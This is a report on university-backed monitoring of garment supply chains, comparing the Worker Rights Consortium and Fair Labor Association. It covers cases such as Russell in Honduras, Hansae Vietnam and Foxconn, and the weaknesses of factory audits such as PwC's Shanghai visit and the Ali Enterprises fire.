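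Universities mostly acted on the finding of the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC). More than 100 cut their ties with Russell during a year-long campaign by the union, students and groups abroad. On 14 November 2009 Fruit of the Loom signed a settlement with the union. According to the WRC, it agreed to offer the 1,200 workers jobs at a new factory, Jerzees Nuevo Día ("New Day"), with substantial back pay, and to let union organisers into all its Honduran plants. It also promised to stay neutral when workers organised and to let an outside party resolve disputes. Bad publicity added to the pressure, so the settlement was not due to the licences alone. But Russell had twice resisted a monitor's findings, then given way after universities began to withdraw their business.

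The gains lasted about 15 years. Workers formed unions at six of the company's seven Honduran plants, including Jerzees Nuevo Día, and unionised plants came to employ more than 7,000 people. From 2016 the company closed the unionised garment factories one after another. Jerzees Nuevo Día shut in April 2025, and the last unionised one was due to close by the end of June, according to *A Leading Garment Brand Exits the High Road* (Worker Rights Consortium [WRC], 2025). Nine in ten of the unionised jobs had gone. *Fruit of the Loom Transformed Workers’ Rights in Honduras* (Chua, 2025) reported accusations of union-busting. The company gave business reasons for the closures, and the WRC had not formally investigated the motive. Other Honduran factories had meanwhile recognised unions, and tens of thousands of the country's garment workers still had collective agreements.

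### Hansae and access to Nike's suppliers

Russell controlled access to its own factory, but a monitor usually needs the brand's help to get into an outside supplier's factory. In October 2015, Nike refused to arrange access to Hansae Vietnam, where workers had gone on strike. The 12-building complex near Ho Chi Minh City employed about 8,500 people and had made college clothing for Nike for more than ten years. Nike told universities that the strike was over a "miscommunication" about a bonus, which the factory had already settled.

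Nike refused to let the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) into a factory in Vietnam, so the WRC interviewed workers elsewhere. Such interviews are especially difficult in Vietnam because the state restricts independent groups. The WRC published its first findings in May 2016. Cornell University and the University of Washington filed complaints with the Fair Labor Association (FLA), whose inspectors Nike did admit. In October 2016, after nine months of refusals and after Georgetown University and the University of Washington intervened, Nike also agreed to a joint visit by both monitors.

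This time the monitors agreed that the Hansae Vietnam complex had serious problems. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Factory Assessment Hansae Vietnam Co., Ltd. (Vietnam)* (2016) describes workers collapsing at their sewing machines from heat and overwork, padlocked exits, and a senior personnel manager in charge of the union. The Fair Labor Association's *Summary Report Hansae Vietnam* (2016) lists 30 findings with 177 sub-findings. One time clock ran ten minutes early. Workers in five buildings said that the company did not renew the contracts of women who became pregnant in their first two years. Other inspectors had visited the complex many times without correcting most of these problems. Brown (2016), in *Hansae Vietnam*, counted 26 audits in 2015 alone.

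Hansae eventually paid $750,000 in back wages, or about $90 for each current worker, reinstated women it had dismissed over pregnancy and began providing better seating. It also promised to gradually remove managers from union office. Then Nike stopped buying from the factory, and Hansae refused to do any more, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Factory* (2017), a summary of the case. A university has no contract with the factory, so it has influence there only while its licensee keeps placing orders.

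The dispute over factory access extended beyond Hansae. Georgetown let its Nike licence expire at the end of 2016 because it and Nike could not agree on labour standards and factory investigations. The International Labor Rights Forum's *Nike Signs Factory Access Agreement* gives more of the credit to students who had occupied the president's office, eight of whom were put on disciplinary probation. Rutgers, Northeastern and Washington were among the other universities reconsidering their ties with Nike. In July 2017 students picketed Nike's store in the Georgetown neighbourhood (Zager, Solis and Adjroud, 2017, *These Georgetown Students Fought Nike—and Won*).

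A month later Nike agreed to use "all economic leverage at its disposal" to get the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) into any supplier making goods for the WRC's affiliates, including for follow-up visits. The WRC's *Update Concerning Nike and Factory Access* (2017) notes that the WRC agreed in return to give advance notice of most visits and to show Nike its findings before publication. Georgetown University's *Georgetown Advances Workers’ Rights Through New Agreement with Nike* (2017) confirms that the terms became part of a new licence, so access no longer depended on Nike's goodwill.

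### A small market and a stalled programme

Under the university codes, a licensee must deal with violations anywhere in a factory that makes college goods, even in buildings used for other customers' orders. The codes therefore cover many workers who do not make college clothing. They do not cover factories that make no college goods, and managers of a factory that makes only a few may not care much about losing those orders.

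In the mid-2000s USAS and the WRC tried to solve this by concentrating college orders. Under their Designated Suppliers Program, licensees would buy a rising share of college clothing, starting at 25%, from approved factories that paid a living wage and respected unions. The WRC expected that wage to average three times the going rate. Unlike ordinary codes, the plan also addressed the price of the clothes and the security of the orders. Licensees would have to sign contracts of at least three years and pay a price high enough to cover the wage, with binding arbitration if they and the factory could not agree on the price.

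An agreement among competitors that affects prices and wages can break US antitrust law, so the WRC asked the Justice Department for clearance. Nova (2008), in *Designated Suppliers Program*, told the universities that the department had declined and the WRC had withdrawn its request. In December 2011 the department reversed its position. Pozen found the scheme acceptable partly because its terms were optional and the factories would be only "a tiny portion of the labor market". By then Rutgers had been waiting four years to begin planning, according to Rutgers University's *Rutgers Gets Green Light to Participate in Program to Increase Wages*. The WRC offered universities a revised version in February 2012, but the programme stalled.

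### What Alta Gracia could sustain

One college licensee tried paying a living wage without waiting for the programme. In 2007 the South Korean company BJ+B closed a cap factory in the Dominican Republic that had supplied Nike and Reebok. Nova told NPR (2013) that 3,500 people lost their jobs and that the industry had come to consider wages of about 80 cents an hour too high. The licensee, Joe Bozich's Knights Apparel, took over the site and opened the Alta Gracia factory there in April 2010. *Crim*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison account by an official who visited, reports that the factory paid its 130 unionised workers $114 a week, when the legal minimum was $33.

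The wage added about 90 cents to the production price of a sweatshirt, according to Georgetown University's *Sewing Hope*. That is small compared with the shop price of most college sweatshirts, but a factory still needs enough orders to cover its other costs. Georgetown researchers predicted that Alta Gracia would break even in its fifth year and make a profit in 2015. It later changed owners and closed in 2021.

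The Worker Rights Consortium's *Alta Gracia Workers Have Received Their Severance, on Time and in Full* (2021) reports that the factory was by then paying 2.5 times the wage at other Dominican garment factories. Workers received an average of $5,145 in severance, nearly a year's pay, and some universities helped by forgiving royalties the company owed them. Alta Gracia paid a living wage for more than a decade, which brands had often implied was impossible. But it had sympathetic universities as customers and a monitor vouching for it, and it still could not stay open. Its closure does not prove that the wage was to blame, since garment factories that pay far less also close often.

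### Affiliation and recent cases

Published counts of Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) affiliates rose from 181 in 2011 to 190 in 2017. The 2017 figure appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nike is facing a new wave of anti-sweatshop protests*. *Worker Rights Consortium (WRC)*, a profile by the international human rights federation FIDH, gives "over 150" for 2021. Membership may have shrunk, or this figure may just be less precise.

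The Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) was still recovering money for workers in 2025. Its *Communications to Affiliate Colleges and Universities* lists a message about $12 million in back pay at 19 college suppliers. In Indonesia, women at two factories supplying Nike and the sportswear company Fanatics had reported groping and verbal abuse. Unions, factories and brands then negotiated the Central Java Agreement, a binding contract that puts union-appointed monitors on the factory floor. The Ford Foundation's *The Worker Rights Consortium* explains that university licences oblige the brands to enforce the agreement, and factories that break it risk losing the brands' orders.

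A dispute over Hong Seng Knitting, a Nike supplier in Thailand, took much longer. In 2020 migrant workers there signed away part of their wages. The WRC concluded in 2021 that managers had used threats and intimidation to make them sign. Clean Clothes Campaign said in *Justifications for migrant worker abuse in Nike supply chain* that a later FLA report excused the violations. In 2025 the WRC updated universities on a Nike plan to compensate the workers, about five years after they lost the pay.

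## The Fair Labor Association and who controls monitoring

The two monitors that disagreed over Russell's Honduran factory differed in who governed and funded them. Companies have no seats on the board of the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) and give it no money. Around 2010, they held a third of the board seats at the Fair Labor Association (FLA) and supplied roughly two-thirds of its income. Critics have long suspected that this corporate role affects what the FLA's inspectors find, and one scholar tested this using nine years of FLA audits.

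### From the White House to a walkout

In August 1995 news broke that a garment factory in El Monte, California, was holding more than 70 people in slavery behind barbed wire. The Kathie Lee Gifford scandal followed in 1996, and that August President Clinton convened the Apparel Industry Partnership, according to *Building a fair labor future* (2024), the Fair Labor Association's anniversary history. Nike, Liz Claiborne, Reebok and L.L. Bean took part, along with two unions and several human rights, consumer and religious groups.

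The partnership published a code of conduct in April 1997 but took another year and a half to agree on how to enforce it. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights* (Anner 2012) describes the bargaining. The unions and some of the NGOs wanted a living wage, public factory addresses, a strict limit on working hours and monitors free of company influence. The companies replied that these terms would deter other firms the scheme needed to attract, such as Wal-Mart. The two sides also fought over countries such as China that did not allow independent unions. The labour side wanted to warn these governments that there could be consequences if they took no steps to respect workers' rights. The companies threatened to leave, and the idea went no further.

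The deal they reached in November 1998 capped the working week at 60 hours and set pay at the legal minimum or the prevailing industry wage. UNITE, the largest clothing workers' union, withdrew within days. Greenhouse (1998), in *Two more unions reject agreement*, reported that the department store workers' union and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, rejected it a day later. The unions objected that inspections would be too infrequent, that pay need not cover a family's basic needs, and that companies could go on buying freely from countries that repressed unions. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a religious group, rejected the deal over the living wage. (Anner dates the walkout to April 1997, but Greenhouse was reporting it as it happened.)

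Some people on the labour side thought the deal was worth having. Lenore Miller of the department store union called it the best agreement of its kind she had seen, though she rejected it, and the International Labor Rights Fund (1998) endorsed it a month later. By leaving, the unions gave up their chance to change the scheme from inside. The seats meant for labour and NGOs went to groups with no factory workers as members.

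### Votes, money and inspections

The Apparel Industry Partnership's *Fair Labor Association Charter Document* (1999) sets out the original rules. The first board had six company seats, six for labour groups and NGOs, one for universities, and a chair who needed the support of two-thirds of the company members and two-thirds of the labour and NGO members. The same majorities were required to change the code, change the share of factories inspected or expel a company. Three company representatives could therefore block a living-wage clause or save another member from expulsion, and three labour or NGO representatives could block any attempt to weaken the code. A simple majority was enough to certify a brand or suspend its certificate. By 2011 universities also had six seats.

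Companies paid the FLA annual dues of between $5,000 and $100,000, depending on their revenue. Universities paid 1% of their licensing income, up to $50,000. In 2010 the FLA took in $4.35 million, including $3.7 million in dues. Anner estimates that companies paid about two-thirds of the dues. Apple later paid $250,000 to join.

Under the charter, each company also picked its own monitors from an FLA-approved list and paid them, with a partial refund in the early years. A monitor could not own shares in the company or accept a fee that depended on its findings, and it normally could not get a quarter or more of its revenue from one company. These rules only partly met critics' objection to Ernst & Young's work for Nike, since a monitor that annoyed its customer could still lose the next job. By the time of Anner's study, the FLA was paying the audit firms itself.

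Outside monitors had to inspect 30% of a company's factories over a start-up period of two or three years, then 10% a year, though the FLA could set the yearly rate between 5% and 15%. Companies could leave out some of the factories that worked for them only briefly or sold them little of their output. They also proposed which factories the monitors should visit first, and the FLA's director was supposed to accept the list if it reflected the risks. The FLA later switched to small random samples. It was inspecting about 5% of Nike's factories a year by 2005, and Anner puts the annual figure for all members at about 3%, or some 120 factories.

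Member companies gave the FLA their factory lists in confidence. Its published audits named the brand and the country but not the factory, so a local union could not compare a report with what its own members knew. The FLA did not require companies to publish their lists until 2019, 14 years after Nike had done so.

The FLA accredits companies after reviewing, over several years, how they monitor suppliers and correct violations. Reebok's footwear business was the first to pass, in 2004, and 30 member companies held accreditation in 2024. Accreditation means a company has a system for finding and fixing abuses, though a shopper could easily think it means the factories are free of abuses.

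### What 805 audits recorded

Anner, a labour scholar at Pennsylvania State University, coded all 805 factory audits that the FLA conducted from 2002 to 2010. The audits contained 14,401 violations. Of these, 40% concerned health and safety, 31% concerned pay, benefits and hours, and 5% concerned freedom of association.

His explanation starts with what companies want from monitoring. A brand gains from learning about a locked fire exit or an underage worker before a journalist does. It gains less from learning that a supplier has sacked union organisers, because the public seems to care less about unions, and a strong union may strike or push up costs. These interests can influence monitoring even if companies give inspectors no orders, because a monitor that presses too hard on union rights may lose members, and their dues, to a more lenient one.

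But union violations are also hard to see. An inspector can photograph a blocked exit and compare payroll with time cards, but the threats and well-timed promotions a manager can use to break a union leave little on paper, and workers may not confide in a stranger on a short visit. The percentages are also a crude measure, because one building may have a dozen safety faults, while the sacking of a whole union committee may count as one violation. A factory where nobody has tried to organise may have no union violations to record.

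Several of Anner's comparisons fit either explanation. The auditors found no union violations in Guatemala throughout the period, although two independent indexes ranked it among the worst countries for labour rights. Across countries, the FLA's scores correlated weakly with those indexes (0.16 and 0.31), while the indexes correlated with each other at 0.63. The audits evidently missed something, but these figures don't explain why. Complaints from workers and their allies had a very different mix of violations, with union violations making up 32% of the total. The WRC was also six times as likely as the FLA to find union violations. But there were only 19 complaints and 56 WRC inspections, and people who complain to a monitor have often already been trying to organise.

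Vietnam is a better test because auditors did not have to detect the main violation. The law did not allow independent unions, so every factory fell short of the international standard. Better Work, a factory programme run by the ILO and the World Bank, failed every Vietnamese factory it assessed on freedom of association. The FLA's auditors recorded an average of one breach per factory, out of 24 union benchmarks, and sometimes left the section blank. At one Adidas supplier, they noted that the suggestion boxes were missing. One auditor wrote in 2008 that all factories in Vietnam failed the standard, but the proposed remedy was to let workers join health and safety committees.

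Poor detection does not explain the Russell case either. The audit firm that the FLA sent to Honduras interviewed workers in groups, many of them inside the factory, sometimes with a manager outside the door. It reported no evidence of hostility to the union "beyond a shadow of doubt". The FLA then hired Goldin, who criticised these methods, but it cleared the closure despite his findings. It changed its mind after universities began cutting their contracts and one of its board members, Lynda Yanz of the Maquila Solidarity Network, put pressure on it.

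The FLA was also weak at correcting violations of union rights. By its own figures for 2007 to 2010, factories fully or partly corrected 38.5% of them, compared with 79% for safety and 85.5% for child labour. Nearly half of the proposed remedies were to write a policy, and another quarter were to hold a training session. Anner found no penalties. Training may help a manager who does not know the law, but it will not stop one who is deliberately breaking a union. The difficulty of detecting violations probably explains much of the 5% figure, but it cannot explain why the remedies were mild once auditors had found them. Company influence is the more likely reason for that.

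### Apple and Foxconn

Apple joined the FLA in January 2012. Thirteen workers had reportedly killed themselves in 2010 at Foxconn, which assembled Apple's phones and tablets in China, and an explosion had killed three more in 2011. The FLA spent 3,000 staff hours investigating three Foxconn factories and surveyed more than 35,000 workers, according to CDRinfo's *Independent Investigation Uncovers Significant Issues On Apple Assembly Line*. The FLA's report was 197 pages long, while most of its audits were under 16.

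All three factories had exceeded both the FLA's limit of 60 hours a week and the Chinese limit of 36 hours' overtime a month. Foxconn paid overtime in half-hour blocks, so workers earned nothing for 29 extra minutes. About 43% of workers had experienced or witnessed an accident. The Maquila Solidarity Network's *Analysis of Fair Labor Association (FLA) investigative report on labour practices* (2012) notes that managers held 40 of the 42 seats on the union committee. The inspectors had therefore identified management's control of the union, but the correction plan gave no date for new elections.

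Foxconn and Apple agreed to 360 changes over 15 months. The FLA checked their progress three times, and by the last visit, in autumn 2013, Foxconn had completed 356, according to iPhone in Canada's *Fair Labor Association Publishes Final Report on Apple's Foxconn Facilities* (2013). The other four all concerned working hours. *Apple Fails to Deliver on Key Labor Rights Promises*, a critique by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, compares the promises with the results.

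| Issue | Promise in March 2012 | Position in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal overtime limit | Full compliance by 1 July 2013 | From March to October, on average 67% of workers at one factory and 56% at another exceeded it. At the third, about 80% did from July. |
| 60-hour week | Immediate compliance | One factory broke the limit in seven weeks out of seven months |
| Union committees | Elections without management interference | Workers held 30% to 41% of seats, and managers the rest |
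| Pay | No loss of income as hours fell, and a study of living costs | No mention in the final report |

The completion score was 98.9%, but it gave every item equal weight, so a small change in procedure counted as much as obeying the law on overtime. The institute was not a neutral critic. *Polishing Apple*, which Nova and Shapiro wrote for the institute, had already attacked the FLA's first check, and Nova ran the rival WRC. But the overtime figures came from the FLA's own final report.

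The inspection brought some safety improvements and somewhat shorter hours, but it covered fewer than a fifth of the workers in Apple's supply chain. Apple had said that the FLA would inspect factories belonging to two other suppliers, Quanta and Pegatron, but by the end of 2013 the FLA had published nothing on either.

### The case for working with companies

Auret van Heerden, who ran the FLA at the time, argued that companies chose whether to join but did not control what followed. Once a company joined, he said in MacDailyNews' *Fair Labor Association reports on Foxconn, looks to correct overtime, safety issues* (2012), the FLA set the rules, had full access to any supplier, owned the information and published its findings. The record supports him, at least on access. A group without Apple's backing probably could not have surveyed 35,000 Foxconn workers, and Nike let the FLA's inspectors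 into Hansae Vietnam while still refusing the WRC's.

He also argued that a big brand's contract could influence a factory more than local law could. That may well be true for child labour, because brands do drop suppliers over it. The argument is weaker for overtime, since Foxconn was still breaking overtime law after 15 months of close attention from one of the world's richest companies.

A shared standard can also save effort. In 2025, seven of the FLA's 59 factory assessments served two or more member companies, which spared those factories a second inspection. Members can also act together when they agree. In 2020 the FLA barred them from buying from Xinjiang in China because of the risk of forced labour, the first time it had ruled out a region. In the 1990s the unions had wanted pressure on repressive governments, but by the time the FLA acted on Xinjiang, other governments had already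 imposed sanctions.

On pay, the FLA has moved some way towards the critics who left. In 2014 it adopted a plan for fair compensation and recognised workers' right to pay that covers basic needs. It later built tools that compare wages with living-wage estimates, and more than 50 companies now use them. This is an advance on Nike's old position that nobody could agree on a definition of a living wage, but pay is still too low. In 2023 workers' pay fell short of a living wage by 18% in Vietnam, 20% in Pakistan and 45% in Bangladesh, according to the Fair Labor Association's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). FLA researchers found that wages in Bangladesh generally rose only when the government raised the minimum or ordered an increase.

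### Two other models

Social Accountability International (SAI), an American body, sets a standard called SA8000, which audit firms use to certify individual factories. A certificate gives a buyer a clearer answer than the FLA's accreditation of companies, but it can also be disastrously wrong. The AFL-CIO's *Responsibility Outsourced* (2013) includes a case against SAI over Ali Enterprises, a factory in Pakistan. The International Trade Union Confederation's *New U.S. Report Exposes Sham Workplace Audits in Supply Chains* (2013) drew attention to certified factories in Pakistan and Bangladesh where hundreds of workers had died in fires. Both publishers are union bodies with a stake in the argument, and the AFL-CIO had rejected the FLA from the start.

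The Fair Wear Foundation (FWF) in Amsterdam is closer to what the American unions had asked for. A Dutch union and the Clean Clothes Campaign approached employers' organisations to set it up in 1999, and its code requires a living wage. It audits factories and checks how brands behave, but certifies neither. Union rights proved difficult there too. *FWF's Approach to Social Dialogue* (2020) sets out a new approach to helping workers organise and negotiate, two decades after the foundation began. Anner did not code Fair Wear's audits, so his study cannot show whether giving unions a role in running a monitor changes what its inspectors record.

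### The FLA in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025 the Fair Labor Association had 58 member companies (with about 125 brands), 135 universities, and 19 labour and civil society groups. Apple was not among the companies. The association's income had tripled since 2010 to $13.1 million, with 53% coming from dues and 37% from project fees. Many of the projects were on farms.

Unions have returned to the Fair Labor Association in small numbers. Four unions from Bangladesh, Pakistan and Türkiye are members, but no US unions are. An official of the Turkish union Öz İplik-İş joined the board in July 2025, according to the association's *FLA welcomes new company members at July 2025 board meeting* (2025).

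The 59 factory assessments in 2025 were about half the annual number in Anner's period. The Fair Labor Association (FLA) might not see this as a decline. In the foreword to its *2011 Annual Report*, the chair of the Ethical Trading Initiative, a British counterpart, called it "superficial to measure success by the number of audits conducted".

The pattern Anner found may also have persisted. The FLA summarised its 2025 factory findings for six countries, including Vietnam and Myanmar, and wrote mostly about hours, safety, record-keeping and grievance procedures. None of the summaries mentions union suppression. In the same year, 21 unlawfully dismissed union leaders got their factory jobs back through the FLA's mediation of complaints. The FLA also reported that all affected workers at Hong Seng Knitting, the Nike supplier in Thailand, had now received full pay for their days of unpaid leave.

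Jeff Vockrodt, chief executive of the Fair Labor Association (FLA), said at an FLA summit in Washington in 2026 that some companies had "retreated from their commitments over the past year", according to the FLA's *FLA hosts its first-ever Fair Labor Global Summit in Washington, DC*. That November the FLA published a joint statement on Bangladesh's review of its minimum wage for garment workers.

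## How factory audits work and why they miss violations

A monitoring body's findings depend on what inspectors can learn during a short factory visit, no matter who runs the body. *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (Human Rights Watch, 2022) cites a trade estimate that auditing firms earn at least $300 million a year from such visits. Outsiders rarely see auditors at work, but in June 2000 Dara O'Rourke, then an assistant professor at MIT, accompanied auditors from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to clothing factories in Shanghai and Seoul. PwC had done more than 6,000 factory audits the year before, for Nike, Disney, Walmart, Gap and others. *Monitoring the Monitors* (O'Rourke, 2000) describes both visits step by step.

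### Before the auditor arrives

The brand usually decides which factory to audit and whether the supplier must pay. One supplier that produced for 70 brands had to pay in nearly half of cases, and fees ranged from $645 to $3,700. A supplier that pays can also shop around for an auditor. The owner of an auditing firm in Asia told Human Rights Watch that suppliers want to know whether his auditors are strict or flexible, and mention the 50 or 100 audits that a flexible firm might get later.

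The fee also limits how long an audit can take. Auditors said they could sometimes negotiate a few more hours but not more days. One contrasted this with an investigation of a single Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days, included interviews away from the factory and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. Brands rarely pay for anything so thorough unless a scandal has made front-page news or the United States threatens an import ban.

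A brand may announce the date of an audit, give only a range of dates, or send auditors unannounced. Notice gives managers time to unblock exits, coach workers and forge records. In China and several other countries, they can hire consultants to help. ISHN's *Fatal flaws of foreign factory audits* mentions "fabrication engineers" who produce several sets of pay and hours records for the same factory.

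Auditors sometimes inspect a factory that isn't making the goods. Inspectors approved a factory in Guangdong that was supposed to be making more than $2 million of goods for Walmart. According to The New York Times' *Fast and Flawed Inspections of Factories Abroad*, workers were sewing all of them at another factory, which had never gone through Walmart's certification.

### Inside the factory

PwC sent two financial accountants with brief training in social auditing to the Shanghai factory, which employed 300 people. They met the managers and then spent 45 minutes walking round the plant. A walk-through can show the physical state of the building that day, if the auditor knows what to look for. The accountants used no checklist and took almost no notes. They noticed locked exits and the lack of an alarm, but overlooked workers in flip-flops beside hot dyeing machines.

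PwC auditors in Seoul missed a spot cleaner containing benzene, a carcinogen the factory's customer had banned. O'Rourke found the same cleaner at a factory near Jakarta that PwC had inspected at least twice in the previous year. PwC staff reportedly said the client had paid them to check only management documents there.

Records can establish hours and pay only if they are genuine. In Shanghai, PwC had managers type the figures into its spreadsheet and found nothing wrong with the time cards. O'Rourke saw that the clock had stamped the starting times, but someone had written the finishing times by hand. Even these doubtful cards showed one worker at 316.5 hours in April, when the legal maximum was 204. An auditor can check such records against evidence managers do not control, like pay slips workers have kept or workers' own counts of the pieces they sewed.

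PwC picked 25 workers to interview, mostly because they looked young or earned little, and gave their names to the managers, who brought the workers in. One auditor questioned each of them for seven to ten minutes in a manager's office. She wrote down a working week of either 50 or 60 hours for every worker, and skipped questions about discipline because they embarrassed her. At the end, she reported only that seven of the workers interviewed did not know how to use a fire extinguisher and that some had no copy of their identity card.

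Even skilled interviewers meet workers whom managers have coached. One auditor in Myanmar and Thailand told Human Rights Watch that workers often deny doing any overtime, so the auditor checks by asking whether they went to the pagoda on Sunday. Some managers warn workers that they will lose their jobs if the audit goes badly. This can be true, because a brand may respond to a bad audit by moving its orders to another factory.

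### The report, the corrective plan and the return visit

PwC's auditors told the Shanghai managers that the factory was in "acceptable" legal compliance. They reported 20 cases of excessive overtime and 20 of incorrect overtime pay, but no problem with freedom of association, although management ran the union. They listed the locked exits among minor safety issues. The auditors then advised the managers to apply for a waiver of the overtime limit. In Seoul they suggested paying a "bonus" instead of the legally required overtime rate.

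The Harvard Crimson (2000) reported PwC's objection that O'Rourke had drawn conclusions about 6,000 visits from two. Two visits cannot show how often auditors make such mistakes. But PwC had known for months that he was coming, so these audits were probably no worse than its usual work.

Audit firms can remove findings from a report before the brand receives it. Than T., an auditor in Myanmar whom Human Rights Watch interviewed under a pseudonym, submitted more than 20 findings and got the report back with nine. Her supervisor said the brand wanted the factory to pass. Another auditor found that a Thai factory made workers take pregnancy tests, and the lead auditor asked for the finding to be put in an email instead of the report. Brands were the clients in both cases, so the pressure to omit findings does not come only from suppliers.

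Because most audit reports are secret, outsiders often cannot tell whether the auditor missed a violation or the brand ignored it. One example is Hansae Vietnam, where problems persisted through 26 audits in 2015. Brown (2017) lists separate visits for Nike, Amazon, Macy's, Kohl's, Hanes and Zara. Brown blames a "don't ask, don't tell" arrangement, in which brands prefer not to hear of costly problems and auditors prefer not to lose clients. This explanation is plausible, but it cannot be confirmed without the 26 reports.

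A corrective plan follows the report. The Shanghai manager accepted every finding and promised to correct them all in the company's new building. An auditor cannot force him to, and the brand might not try. A year after one audit, Than T. met someone from the brand who was surprised to hear about the problems she had reported.

Auditors may then return, often to check only the earlier violations. The best evidence on these visits comes from *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), which analysed 16,795 audits that one large firm conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Compared with a factory's first audit, its second recorded 0.9 fewer violations on average and its fourth 2.8 fewer. Factories may have corrected the violations or become better at hiding them, and the counts alone cannot distinguish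 between the two.

### The leaked audit of a Nike supplier

The Ernst & Young audit that embarrassed Nike in November 1997 covered Tae Kwang Vina, a shoe factory near Ho Chi Minh City with about 10,000 workers. An insider had given the audit to O'Rourke, who was then inspecting Vietnamese factories for a UN agency.

Its worst findings were about the air. Ernst & Young (1997) reported that toluene, a solvent that can damage the liver, kidneys and nervous system, exceeded Vietnam's legal limit by 6 to 177 times in parts of the factory. Of 165 workers examined in three sections that used chemicals, 128 (77%) had respiratory disease. (Greenhouse (1997), in *Nike Shoe Plant in Vietnam Is Called Unsafe for Workers*, applied that percentage to the whole workforce.) Ernst & Young copied both results from provincial health officials, who had tested the air and examined the workers in 1996. In one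 important check of their own, the auditors compared the list of sick workers with the payroll and found that several were still working with chemicals.

The auditors sampled the hours of 50 workers and noted 48 cases above the legal maximum. They found that basic wages averaged $45 a month, above the local minimum of $40, but that the factory was underpaying night workers for their rest hour. They also interviewed 50 workers, of whom 40 were satisfied with their pay and 46 found the overtime acceptable. Most had never read Nike's code.

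O'Rourke visited the factory three times that year and interviewed workers confidentially off site. They described forced overtime, physical and verbal abuse, and illegal pay practices, according to Mother Jones' *Leaked Audit* (1997). The Ernst & Young audit mentioned fines for talking at work but no physical abuse. O'Rourke told Greenhouse that the workers Ernst & Young interviewed had been too scared to speak candidly, and that pay there was the lowest of the 50 factories he had visited in Vietnam. In October, workers told him they were still exposed to chemicals without protection.

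Ernst & Young concluded that the factory had complied with Nike's code, even though its auditors had found the factory breaking laws that the code required it to obey. The firm said it had performed only the procedures Nike "specifically instructed" it to perform, and would not comment on whether these were sufficient.

A Nike spokesman argued that the leak "shows our system of monitoring works". He was right about air quality, since Nike had known the facts for ten months. The company said it had since cut the working week from 65 hours to 45 and installed more fans. But it had not measured the chemicals again, so it did not know whether the air now met legal limits.

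### How the choice of auditor changes the count

Two auditors can visit the same factory and record different numbers of violations. To estimate how much depends on the auditor, Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory by different teams, controlling for the year and other circumstances. The auditing firm assigned staff mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending its strictest auditors to the worst factories.

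| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded, against an average of 6.5 |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer (0.3) |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more (0.35) |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more (nearly 0.5) |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member | 0.14 more |
| Supplier or its agent paid, rather than the brand | 8% fewer (0.6) |
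| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, but not statistically significant |

More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each additional year of experience added less. A postgraduate degree made no significant difference. Auditors told the researchers that women on the factory floor speak more openly to other women, which may explain the gender result, but this cannot be confirmed from the data.

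Each effect is small, but they add up. A well-trained, mixed team that is new to the factory and paid by the brand might record about two more violations than a team with none of these advantages. Nobody knows how many violations the factories had, so a higher count is only a rough sign of a better audit. The researchers also left out freedom of association, because auditors interpreted it differently from country to country.

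### What only workers can report

Harassment and union-busting can leave no physical evidence or paperwork, only the memories of the people involved. The auditor then has a day or two to find a worker who is willing to talk and, usually, a second source. Witnesses may also have left the factory. An auditor in Indonesia told Human Rights Watch he had heard that managers ended the contracts of pregnant workers, but the women had left by the time he arrived and he could not confirm it.

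ELEVATE, a large auditing firm, has compared its audits with its surveys of workers. In Bangladesh, 30% of surveyed workers had seen or experienced sexual harassment, while the audits recorded inhumane treatment, a broader category, at a rate of 0.18%. In India, the figures were 28% and 0.8%. The gap is not an exact error rate, because the surveys count workers and the audits count findings. But if almost a third of workers have encountered harassment, most large factories must have had some. ELEVATE acknowledges that audits "are not designed to capture" harassment or forced labour.

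Auditors also avoid the subjects of abuse and union rights. Taipei Times (2013), reprinting a New York Times investigation, describes workers who said guards had beaten or sexually harassed them, which the audit did not mention. Union-busting is hard to detect, but PwC's auditors barely looked for it. At the Seoul factory, one skipped every question about freedom of association because "there is no union in this factory". PwC audited 13 factories in seven countries for the same university project, including China, Mexico, Pakistan and El Salvador, and found no union violation in any of them.

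### Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012, *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned*). The Italian auditing company RINA had issued the factory an SA8000 certificate three weeks earlier, on 20 August.

Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reported that the certificate covered nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages. Escape from a fire was therefore within RINA's remit, and RINA has not argued otherwise. It maintains that the factory met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed afterwards.

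Some evidence supports this defence. A former worker told the Clean Clothes Campaign that managers installed fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came. If so, the auditors may have accurately described conditions that existed only during their visits. The bars on the windows are harder to explain this way, because removing them for a visit is harder than unlocking a door.

It is also unclear how closely anyone inspected the factory. Pakistan Today, citing The New York Times, wrote that two inspectors visited in August, but Labour Behind the Label, a British campaign group, wrote that the auditors had reportedly never been there. RINA had used a subcontractor, which may explain the conflicting accounts.

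The main buyer, the German retailer KiK, relied on more than the certificate. It said in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent firm had audited the factory four times, "until no fire safety findings were left". The last audit was in December 2011, nine months before the workers died in the fire.

In 2020 a Karachi court treated the fire as arson. It sentenced two former members of a political party to death and four gatekeepers to life in prison, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*. Even in an arson attack, whether people can get out depends on the exits. Survivors and labour groups had filed a complaint against RINA in 2018 with the Italian office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. They alleged that RINA should have found child labour and forced overtime as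 well as the deficient fire systems. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families, Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* (2020) reported. The Italian office recommended that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture".

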